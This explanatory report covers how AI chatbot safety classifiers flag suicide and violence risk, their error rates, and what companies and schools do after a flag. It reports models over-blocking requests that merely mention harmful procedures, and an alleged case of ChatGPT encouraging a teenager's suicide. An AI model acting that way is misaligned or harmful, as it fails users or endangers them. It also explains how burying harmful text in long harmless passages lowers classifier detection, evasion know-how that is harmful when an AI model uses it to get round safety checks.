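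The company checked the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because a mistake in a note can affect conversations in which the user never mentions the subject. A note that turned "my brother threatened me" into "the user threatened his brother" would make ChatGPT treat the user as a possible danger to his brother. In ordinary chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. This suggests that the notes don't make everyday replies worse, but it is a weak test of the system's accuracy because most everyday chats contain nothing for it to get wrong.

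### Indirect language, slang and sarcasm

Classifiers detect plain statements most easily. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) separates explicit suicidal ideation from implicit ideation, which people express through metaphor, sarcasm or beliefs, such as the belief that the world would be better off without them. It proposes measuring how much a detector's performance differs between the two. An overall score may not show this difference if the test contains mostly explicit messages.

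Private language is even harder to detect, because no list of slang can include a user's personal code. One Ash user explained a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier didn't flag it, but the chatbot recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources.

Classifiers can at least learn shared slang, though it keeps changing. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos that two Chinese platforms, Douyin and Kwai, had recommended to teenagers. At least 11% had coded terms in their titles, captions or speech, and many of these terms were everyday phrases. The makers of these public videos had a reason to hide their meaning from moderators. Someone confiding in a chatbot may have less reason to do so, but may still use coded terms they have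 learned online.

Sarcasm and banter can cause false alarms as well as misses. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite research in which a widely used toxicity detector rated the accounts of many prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The drag queens were using mock insults to show solidarity. A chatbot's classifier could raise a similar false alarm over "I'm going to murder her" from someone whose sister has borrowed a dress.

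### Other languages and dialects

In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful answers in English but 43% in seven other languages, averaged over all its categories. It also raised fewer false alarms in those languages, 3% compared with 11% in English, so part of the gap may come from the score threshold for flagging an answer. If the classifier gives lower scores to everything in Thai, a threshold that works in English will be too high for Thai. Setting a separate threshold for each language would help in that case, but not if the classifier can't distinguish harmful Thai from harmless Thai.

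Sabadin and colleagues tested for this second problem in 11 languages, using hateful sentences and harmless ones that look similar, such as an attack and a statement of solidarity that contain the same slur. The five openly available systems they tested did worse than individual native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

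Classifiers can also misjudge English dialects. Sabadin and colleagues describe research from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. All this evidence concerns hate speech and offensive language, so the error rates for suicide and violent intent could be quite different. If classifiers have the same weakness there, a person whose language the system handles poorly might not see a crisis banner, while one whose dialect it mistakes for aggression might be reviewed for violence.

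Most safety training data is in English, and *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful prompts in languages with little training data connect only weakly to what models have learned about harm in English. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 of them gave harmful answers more readily in English than in languages with little data. That study measured what chatbots refuse rather than what classifiers flag. For both chatbots and classifiers, a company has to test each language because it can't assume which ones are less safe.

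### Long conversations and quoted text

Reading more of a conversation can help a classifier understand a message, but longer text can also make harmful content harder to detect. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short harmful texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 classifiers or versions of classifiers. On average, they caught 76% of the harmful texts when the whole passage was about 250 words long, but only 25% when it was about 32,000 words. Llama Guard 4's detection rate fell from 55.5% to 7.3%, while the rate for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 83.7% to 68.9%.

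To find out why, Chen and colleagues also filled long texts with copies of the harmful passage. Detection then fell much less, from 85% to 67.5%, so most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text, not length. They also examined the internal workings of six of the classifiers. As the harmless text grew, attention to the harmful part fell, and the score for "unsafe" dropped relative to the score for "safe".

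Splitting the text into pieces and checking each one reversed much of the drop in detection. This works if one piece contains all the evidence. It would fail in the example above if the goodbye letter and "they'll all be sorry" ended up in different pieces. Wikipedia passages also differ from a conversation, where the surrounding messages are often about the same trouble and make the danger clearer. Real long chats may therefore be easier to classify than these texts, but this can't be assumed.

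Quoted text causes the opposite error. A user may paste a threat from an ex-partner and ask what to do, and a classifier that reacts to the threatening words may flag the victim. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes blocked requests that merely mentioned harmful procedures, because they applied general ideas of what is unsafe instead of the test's instructions, which allowed such requests. OpenAI warns developers that its moderation model may even flag a chatbot's refusal, because the refusal discusses the harmful subject.

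### Whether to train one classifier on both risks

A single classifier for suicide and violence would be cheaper to run than two, and training on each risk might help it detect the other. Both tasks require using context to tell a real plan from a joke, a story or a question. The study of 61 model configurations found that models refuse different types of harm mainly through one shared mechanism. Learning what the two risks have in common could help a classifier flag a message like "they'll all be sorry" before it is clear who is at risk.

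But that shared sense could also make the two harder to tell apart. Goel and colleagues' results suggested that chatbots may refuse suicidal users through the same mechanism they use for criminal requests, a confusion that a detector should avoid. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier that merges several hazards but keeps self-harm separate, because its signals don't combine cleanly with those of the other hazards. Public data contains few examples of self-harm, so the separate category has little to train on.

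The most relevant test comes from Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*. Their filter, from the health technology company Verily, first decides whether a message shows any crisis and then which of eight types it shows. A message can have more than one. They compared it with two general moderation models on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises:

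| Real cases that each system caught | Verily's filter | OpenAI's moderation model | NVIDIA's moderation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 94.4% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Self-harm | 93.9% | 70.2% | 84.0% |
| Violence towards others | 99.2% | 91.6% | 100% |

Verily's filter got at least one type wrong in 9.8% of the messages it flagged, so it mostly distinguished the eight types. For the other two systems, any flag counted as a correct detection, even if it was for the wrong reason. Their high scores for violence therefore don't prove that they recognised violent intent.

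The test was also fairly easy. About 91% of the crisis messages were explicit, and the harmless ones concerned things like appointments, insurance and diet, so the test didn't show whether a classifier could tell an angry joke from a threat. On a second set of messages, which covered only suicide and self-harm, the specificity of Verily's filter fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one harmless message in seven.

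These results support using one shared component to read the text while scoring each risk separately. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that training a classifier to state the user's intent made its judgements of harm more accurate, which suggests a further improvement. For these two risks, the stated intent could include whom the user may want to hurt. None of these studies directly compares joint and separate training. A fair experiment would train the same model on suicide alone, violence alone and both together, then test all three versions on ambiguous messages, with and without the earlier conversation.

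## False alarms and missed cases: why the two risks differ

A classifier with the same error rates for suicide and violence can be right about nearly everyone it flags for suicide and wrong about nearly everyone it flags for violence, simply because one risk is far more common. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are real, depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate:

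*PPV* = (*sensitivity* × *base rate*) ÷ [*sensitivity* × *base rate* + (1 − *specificity*) × (1 − *base rate*)]

The top of the fraction is the share of all users whom the classifier flags correctly, and the bottom is that share plus the share it flags by mistake.

### The same detector on both risks

The calculation below assumes a detector that covers 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's total. Each week it catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000, a specificity of 99.99%. That specificity is generous, since Verily's filter reached 99.2% on easy messages. For suicide, the calculation uses OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.15%. Nobody has published a base rate for violence, so it assumes that one user in ten million is preparing an attack. That figure is a guess, and the true one could easily be ten times higher or lower.

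| | Suicidal planning or intent | Preparing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.15% (OpenAI's estimate) | 1 in 10 million (assumed) |
| Real cases | 1,800,000 | 120 |
| Real cases flagged | 1,620,000 | 108 |
| Real cases missed | 180,000 | 12 |
| Harmless users flagged | about 119,800 | about 120,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 93% | 0.09%, or 1 in 1,100 |

The number of false alarms is almost the same for both risks, because nearly all users are neither suicidal nor planning an attack. The 1.6 million correct flags for suicide outnumber the false alarms, but there are only 108 correct flags for violence, so a reviewer would have to read about 1,100 flagged conversations to find one attacker.

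These results depend heavily on specificity:

| Harmless users wrongly flagged | Suicide flags that are real | Violence flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 1 in 111,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 57% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1 in 110 |

Sensitivity matters much less. Even if a detector caught all 120 attackers, 999 of every 1,000 violence flags would still be false. A higher base rate would raise the share of real flags more. If one user in 100,000 were preparing an attack, about 8% of violence flags would be real. At the original base rate, half would be real only if the detector wrongly flagged no more than one harmless user in 11 million.

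The calculation also counts users, whereas classifiers usually score messages, and every message is another chance of a false alarm. If the detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, and each user sent 50 messages a week, it would wrongly flag about one harmless user in 200. Only 21% of suicide flags would then be real. (This assumes that the errors are independent, which they aren't quite, because someone who jokes about murder once will probably do it again.)

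Part of the contrast arises because the two detectors count different things as a real case. The suicide detector looks for something people have written, while the violence detector looks for people who are preparing an attack, which they may never mention. If the suicide detector had to find people who would die by suicide within the week, it would do badly too, with fewer than 2% of its flags correct even at the same very good error rates. About one person in 10,000 in the general population dies by suicide each year, which would mean only roughly 2,300 of the 1.2 billion users each week.

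### How sure a company should be before it acts

A false alarm and a missed case both do harm, and a company can compare the two. Let *p* be the probability that the risk is real, *F* the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of failing to act on a real case. If the company acts, it does harm only when the flag is false, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is better when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

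*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

*M* should include only the harm that the action would have prevented. If a message to a parent would prevent the harm in half of real cases, *M* is half the harm at stake.

The costs below are invented, and only their ratio matters:

| Action | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a crisis banner | 199 times as high | 0.5% |
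| Messaging a parent about suicide risk | 4 times as high | 20% |
| Sending police to a possible attacker | 99 times as high | 1% |

A banner is easy to justify because only 0.5% of flags need to be real. Even the detector with the lowest specificity in the table is far above that, with 12% of its suicide flags real. The main limit is that people may stop reading banners they see all the time.

A mistaken message to a parent can start a family conflict or reveal something a teenager had good reason to hide. Suicide flags, at 93%, are well above the 20% needed, but when the detector scores 50 messages per user, they fall to 21%, which is barely enough. A company that tested its classifier only on single messages might not notice this drop.

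Police need less certainty than a parent because an attack can kill many people, which makes a miss extremely harmful. But a violence flag alone means only a 0.09% probability that the person is an attacker, well short of the 1% police need. Suppose human reviewers then read every flagged conversation and pass on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 97 attackers and 1,200 harmless people, so the probability rises to 7.5%. By this rule the police should visit all of them, about 12 harmless people for every attacker.

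Whether that is acceptable depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and reasonable people will disagree. Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad would want a probability above 10% before sending police, and so would send them to nobody. Someone who thinks it is more than about 1,100 times as bad would send police to everyone the software flagged, roughly 120,000 people a week. That would be absurd, because no police force could investigate so many people properly, and a hurried visit might not stop an attack anyway. Users would also stop confiding in the chatbot, a harm that doesn't appear when each case is considered separately.

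The formula also compares acting only with doing nothing, but a company nearly always has a less drastic option, such as reading more of the conversation. For a suicidal user, a police visit can cause serious harm, which raises *F* and lowers *M*. If the visit would do more harm than good even when the risk is real, it isn't justified at any probability.

### Measured error rates from Ash

The January 2026 audit of the mental health chatbot Ash provides measured error rates. In the blind check of 600 conversations, the audit's language model caught all 6 real cases and left alone 589 of the 594 harmless ones, a specificity of 99.2%. It therefore raised 11 flags, of which 6 were real:

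6 ÷ (6 + 5) = 54.5%

With so few real cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54.1% to 100%. The share of flagged cases that are real could be from about 23% to 83%.

Stamatis and colleagues deliberately accepted the false alarms. Clinicians read the flagged conversations afterwards, so a false flag took them a few minutes to check, while a missed case would go unread. The cost rule uses the same reasoning, here with a low *F* and a high *M*.

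About 1% of the 600 conversations contained a real risk, nearly seven times OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for ChatGPT users. If the rate were 0.15% and the error rates stayed the same, about 15% of flags would be correct. If only one in ten million conversations contained a real risk, about one flag in 84,000 would be correct. But the error rates might be different on ChatGPT. People use Ash to talk about their mental health, so even a harmless conversation may resemble a dangerous one, while most ChatGPT conversations about recipes or spreadsheets should be easy to dismiss.

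Ash itself offered crisis resources in all six real cases. When researchers see no failures in *n* trials, they can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate as 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5% of all conversations. Only about 1% of conversations needed crisis resources, so failing in 0.5% of all conversations would mean missing about half of those that did.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth received research funding from it. Blinding the clinicians protects against some bias, but the transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the clinicians' labels. Users who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who don't.

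### Predicting what people will do

The clinicians in the Ash audit judged what users had said. Predicting what somebody will do is much harder, even with years of medical records. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 models from 17 studies covering more than 14 million people. Most of the models classified patients well overall, but for most of them, at most 1% of the patients predicted to die by suicide did so.

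Machine learning hasn't solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms were no better than the older questionnaires, with a sensitivity of 45% to 82% and a specificity of 91% to 95%. Some studies reported much better predictions because researchers had chosen samples in which about half the people had harmed themselves, a far higher rate than a hospital would see.

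To show the effect of the base rate, Spittal and colleagues calculated how one algorithm would do in different groups. They assumed that it flags people who will harm themselves ten times as often as people who won't:

| Group and outcome within a year | Base rate | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| General population: suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Patients discharged after treatment for self-harm: suicide | 2% | 17% |
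| The same patients: further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The hypothetical chatbot detector is 9,000 times as likely to flag a real case as a harmless one. That might be achievable when recognising explicit statements of intent, but nothing in this research suggests that any algorithm can come close when predicting a death.

Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding which patients get treatment. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of everyone treated for self-harm, treat the risk factors that can change and provide aftercare. A chatbot following the same approach would respond to what each person says they need, rather than help only those with the highest risk scores.

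Risk scores still carry some information. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* used health records to rank visits to mental health specialists by risk. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths, yet only 0.26% of the patients with those scores died by suicide within 90 days. Such a score might justify a phone call from a nurse, which is inexpensive and could help even patients who would not have died by suicide, but it would be a poor reason to hospitalise anyone against their will.

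Predictions get even worse over short periods, which are what matter in an emergency. *Suicide risk assessment* (2026) models this for patients who have recently left psychiatric hospital, a group at unusually high risk. Over a year, there would be about 77 false positives for every correct prediction of suicide. Over a single day, there would be at least 4,600, because so few deaths happen on any one day. These figures are calculations from published rates, not direct observations. A company deciding whether to call an ambulance tonight faces the same problem.

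Serious violence is no easier to predict. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* cites research finding that predictions of rare events, including suicide and homicide, had not improved in 50 years. *A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* tested a simple screening tool on 13,806 patients who had left hospital in Sweden. Even among the patients the tool did not classify as low risk, few were convicted of violent crimes.

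For mass attacks, the most useful warning sign may be what threat assessment professionals call leakage, which *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* defines as telling a third party about an intention to harm a target. Even if many attackers reveal their plans, it doesn't follow that people who talk about such plans are probably attackers, because vastly more people say violent things than carry out attacks. *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* notes that many people share mass shooters' experiences and behavior, but only a tiny fraction of them go on to attack. Real leakage can also take the form of a joke, so software that ignored every joke would miss some attackers.

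Research on past attackers can't show how often a warning sign is a false alarm unless it also includes people who didn't attack. *Cumulative and co-occurring strains among mass public shooting perpetrators* (2026), for example, had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how common the same hardships are among peaceful people. Threat assessment professionals therefore investigate each case instead of matching people to a profile, but a chatbot company rarely knows enough about a user to do the same.

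### What happened when schools tried it

Many American schools already use software that scans children's writing for both self-harm and violence. A New York Times investigation, quoted in NextDraft's *Talking Out of School*, cited some industry estimates that it covers close to half of the country's schoolchildren. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, found 14 companies selling such monitoring and studied their websites. Ten said they used AI to flag pupils' activity, but only six said a human team reviewed the flags. Twelve monitored pupils around the clock, and two offered to respond to crises themselves, which could include calling the police.

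The companies rarely publish their false alarm rates. The best figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, where a program called Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, found that school officials had dismissed almost two-thirds of them as non-issues. More than 200 came from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". These alerts also covered subjects such as nudity, so they don't give an error rate for suicide or violence alone.

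Other schools report similar mistakes. According to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024), students in Missouri told the Times that the software had flagged messages about hunting trips and research into the Ku Klux Klan. Stateline's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024) describes a case in Delaware where a different program alerted a counsellor after a primary school pupil searched for "how to die", but the child was not at risk.

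A false alarm can have much worse consequences than a call to a counsellor. In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tan and called her Mexican. She replied in a school chat with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. A state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had misused the product and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

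The Tennessee law removed the chance to gather more evidence before taking the most drastic step. Anyone who read the preceding messages could have seen the teasing. Lurye also describes a Florida girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company told the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. This case is closer to a chatbot company's position because Snapchat itself made the report.

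Supporters of monitoring software say it saves lives, and in some cases that seems right. In Missouri, a girl texted a friend at night that she planned to kill herself. An alert reached the school's head counsellor, who contacted the police. The girl had already begun the attempt when an officer reached her and helped rush her to hospital. Officials in Lawrence credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

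It is much harder to know how often the software makes a difference, because a friend or parent might have raised the alarm anyway in some of these cases. Researchers who had interviewed school staff wrote in Time in 2024 that no study had followed up flagged pupils to see how many were really at risk, or counted the at-risk pupils whom the software missed. So the sensitivity of these systems is unknown, even after years of use on millions of children. Newsday, reporting on a 2025 investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press, said no independent study has shown that monitoring measurably reduces suicide or violence.

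Schools' responses also make it hard to separate help from harm. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging. The researchers writing in Time found that many schools automatically sent suicide alerts to the police at weekends and during holidays, when no staff were available to read them. They also heard about a school that had suspended a pupil with a mental health problem instead of sending the pupil to a counsellor.

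Even a correct alert can expose things a pupil wanted to keep private. Records from schools in Vancouver, Washington, showed that at least six students may have been outed to officials after writing about their sexuality or gender. The district had accidentally given reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, which had no password protection. Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle after a trial in which, according to an LGBTQ+ advocate, a self-harm alert led to a student being outed to their family. Another student had complained of losing trust in teachers, and the school board decided that the software wasn't worth the risk to such relationships. A chatbot company that messages parents could do similar damage, because teenagers who learn that the chatbot may report them might stop telling it anything.

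Outsiders have struggled to get the information needed to weigh these harms against the benefits. Students in Lawrence sued over the monitoring, and the district later replaced Gaggle with another product. When the students asked for records about the switch, the district produced none, and a federal judge ruled that this broke the state's open-records law, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*.

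One school chatbot, Alongside, does a quick check with the pupil before acting on a flag. Its software screens what pupils write for self-harm, suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, abuse and harassment. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* explains that the bot then tells the pupil it is concerned they are at risk of serious harm and asks whether it has understood correctly. A pupil who says yes can indicate whether they are thinking of hurting themselves, thinking of hurting someone else, afraid of someone or worried about another person. If they confirm a severe problem, the bot asks how severe it is, gives them a helpline and works through a safety plan with them, while the system alerts school staff.

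A question like this could clear up many false alarms about jokes and homework before anyone contacts the police. The answer is less reliable when the concern is violence, because a pupil planning an attack has an obvious reason to say no. Alongside's clinical staff therefore review every denial within 24 hours. That is probably soon enough to sort out a misread essay, but it could be too late if the threat is real.

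## What happens after a suicide or self-harm flag

Most suicide and self-harm flags stay between the company and the user. The assistant answers more carefully, or a helpline number appears on the screen, and nobody else finds out. In some cases OpenAI will also contact a parent or a friend, but only if the user has linked accounts with that parent or named that friend beforehand. The possible steps, from mildest to most intrusive, are these:

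| Step | Who decides | What other people learn | Whether the user has agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A changed reply | The model, or software that switches to another model | Nothing | Nobody asks |
| A helpline banner | A classifier | Nothing | The user can ignore it |
| Talking to a counsellor | The user | Whatever the user tells them | Yes |
| An alert to a parent | Software, then human reviewers | That the teenager may be in danger, but not what they wrote | To linking the accounts, but not to the particular alert |
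| An alert to a trusted contact | Software, then human reviewers | That suicide came up in a worrying way, but not what the user wrote | Yes, in advance |
| Emergency services | The user or, in principle, the company | At least who and where the user is, and why someone is worried | Not necessarily |

OpenAI's reviewers look at the case before the company sends either kind of alert, so the user loses some privacy even if the reviewers decide not to alert anyone.

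### Helplines and counsellors

A changed reply can be hard to notice. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was starting to move some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which it believes apply safety guidelines more consistently.

After a flag, Claude can show a banner that lists crisis services for the user's location, as Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains. The banner may also offer a safety plan tool from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. Making a plan takes about five minutes and requires no account. Anthropic says that using these resources doesn't affect a user's account, and that it sends nothing from the conversation to the helplines or to Koko. After a banner appears, the user won't see another for about two hours. This should keep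 people from getting tired of banners, but someone who gets worse during that time has to rely on what Claude writes.

Helplines aren't completely confidential. Anthropic tells users that a helpline generally won't contact anyone else unless the responder believes there is immediate, serious danger, and that responders usually try to work with the caller first. A banner can therefore lead indirectly to an emergency visit. But a trained responder makes that decision after speaking to the caller, which is a much better basis for it than a classifier's score.

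The user still has to make the call, so none of this is the warm handoff that clinicians prefer. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach directly through ChatGPT, and that this would take time to get right, but it doesn't appear to have launched one. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at Johns Hopkins, says in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that a person who intends to die needs to reach a human trained in suicide risk assessment, and that chatbots don't make that connection.

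### Alerts to parents

A parent who wants alerts from ChatGPT first has to link accounts with their teenager. Either can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. The teenager can later unlink the accounts, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent. If software detects signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team reviews the situation. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was adding alerts about eating disorders.

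OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says that some alerts will be false alarms, but that this is better than staying silent. That is probably right for most families. But some teenagers are in distress because of the parent who would receive the alert, and the announcement doesn't mention an exception for them.

OpenAI estimates a user's age from signals such as the age of the account, the hours when the user is active and the topics they discuss. But an estimate alone can't trigger an alert, because without a linked account OpenAI has no parent to contact.

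In the most thorough outside test of the alerts, they rarely arrived. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that Common Sense Media's research arm tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after ChatGPT's teen version launched in August 2026. On more than a dozen newly linked accounts, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, sometimes for up to an hour, and no alert reached the parent's account. Alerts came only for accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total. ChatGPT also left out more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary.

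OpenAI disputes the results. It told Fried (2026) in *Not safe for kids* that much of the testing happened before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, replied in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.

Two alerts in 450 prompts is not a measure of sensitivity, because many prompts came from the same accounts and not every prompt called for an alert. The institute's theory that alerts depend on an account's history also rests on very few alerts. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a parent who links accounts one evening out of fear for their child may get no alerts that night.

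In the same test, age prediction never switched accounts registered to adults to the teen version during many days of testing, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. OpenAI says the system deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that these users get some extra protection in the meantime. This caution makes sense because users can easily lie about their age, but two weeks is a long time for a child in crisis to wait.

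Other companies have handled younger users differently. Anthropic requires users of Claude's app to be 18 or over, so it has no parental alerts. Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, and that November it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to see the topics their teenagers discuss with its AI characters, but this is less useful in an emergency than an alert because the parent has to check. The crisis resources that Saltz and Leibowicz found on Google's Gemini go only to the user.

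### A contact chosen in advance

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched on 7 May, that lets adult users name one adult, such as a friend or relative, as a contact. The contact has a week to accept. If software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation with the contact. Reviewers then decide whether to send an alert, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

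The alert says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and asks the contact to get in touch. It doesn't quote the chat, and it says that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* promises that the user will receive a warning before any conversation goes to reviewers for this purpose or any alert goes out. This process relies much more on the user's consent than the one for teenagers does. Either person can end the arrangement at any time, though OpenAI doesn't explain what happens if a user removes the contact just after the warning.

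The feature's reach depends mainly on how many people sign up. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). ChatGPT had never told the reporter, her editor or several other users about it. A colleague who opened a new account saw no mention of it, and when she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI said the feature doesn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts.

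A rough calculation shows why OpenAI might not be in a hurry to promote it. Suppose 5% of the estimated 1.8 million weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent had named a contact and every one of those cases went to a reviewer for ten minutes:

1,800,000 × 0.05 = 90,000 reviews a week

90,000 × 10 minutes = 15,000 hours a week

That would take about 400 full-time reviewers, and more to keep every review under an hour at night. OpenAI describes a "small team". So either far fewer people have signed up, or review requires much more than an explicit sign of suicidal intent.

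Psychologists who spoke to NPR saw some value in the idea. Ursula Whiteside runs a suicide prevention nonprofit whose peer support groups include people who have survived suicide attempts. In focus groups, members said they would like to set up such a contact while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure about the idea for people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. They often believe they are a burden on others, which makes it hard to ask a friend to be on call for them.

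### Whether OpenAI calls the police

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", and this policy probably still holds for adults. In its April 2026 statement on violence, OpenAI neither repeated nor withdrew it. The company mentioned notifying the police only about danger to other people, and wrote that in the most serious self-harm cases ChatGPT directs users to seek emergency help themselves. OpenAI also says that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. If the policy still holds, an adult who tells ChatGPT that they are about to die should get crisis resources, and OpenAI may alert a friend, but it won't call an ambulance.

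The police can still ask OpenAI for a user's data. According to OpenAI's report on government requests, the company may disclose data after a formal emergency request if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury "to a person". That wording doesn't exclude the user. If a family reports a suicidal son missing, the police could therefore ask for his data, even though OpenAI wouldn't have called them.

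For teenagers, OpenAI has announced a different policy but has not published the details. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI announces measures to protect teens using ChatGPT* that if a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts and the company can't reach the parents, it "will contact the authorities in case of imminent harm". When parental controls launched at the end of September 2025, OpenAI was still working out when and how to do this. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) and the August launch announcement for the teen version both describe alerts to parents, but neither mentions emergency services, so a parent can't tell whether OpenAI would call anyone if the alert went unread.

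Anthropic has a protocol for cases in which a third party, such as another user, reports a concern about a person's safety. The company assesses how specific and imminent the suicide risk is, but it doesn't list the actions it might then take.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life (ABC7 News, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*). His parents and OpenAI disagree about how ChatGPT affected him and what OpenAI should have done.

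According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. His parents say OpenAI never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. They also allege that the company "intentionally" weakened its self-harm safeguards before he died, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*.

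The complaint adds that OpenAI's moderation technology can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, a figure repeated in Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*. This figure is less impressive than it looks because signs of suicidal thoughts are so rare. OpenAI estimates that they appear in about 0.05% of messages, so software that never flagged anything would be correct for about 99.95% of them. The number of flags on Adam's messages is much stronger evidence that the software had detected something.

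If that number is correct, detection was not the main failure. In August 2025, OpenAI said its safeguards included human review for users who were planning to harm others. For self-harm, it described only trained replies, blocked replies and helplines, so a very high score could change what ChatGPT wrote to Adam but, as far as OpenAI had described, could not bring in another person. Alerts to parents didn't start until September.

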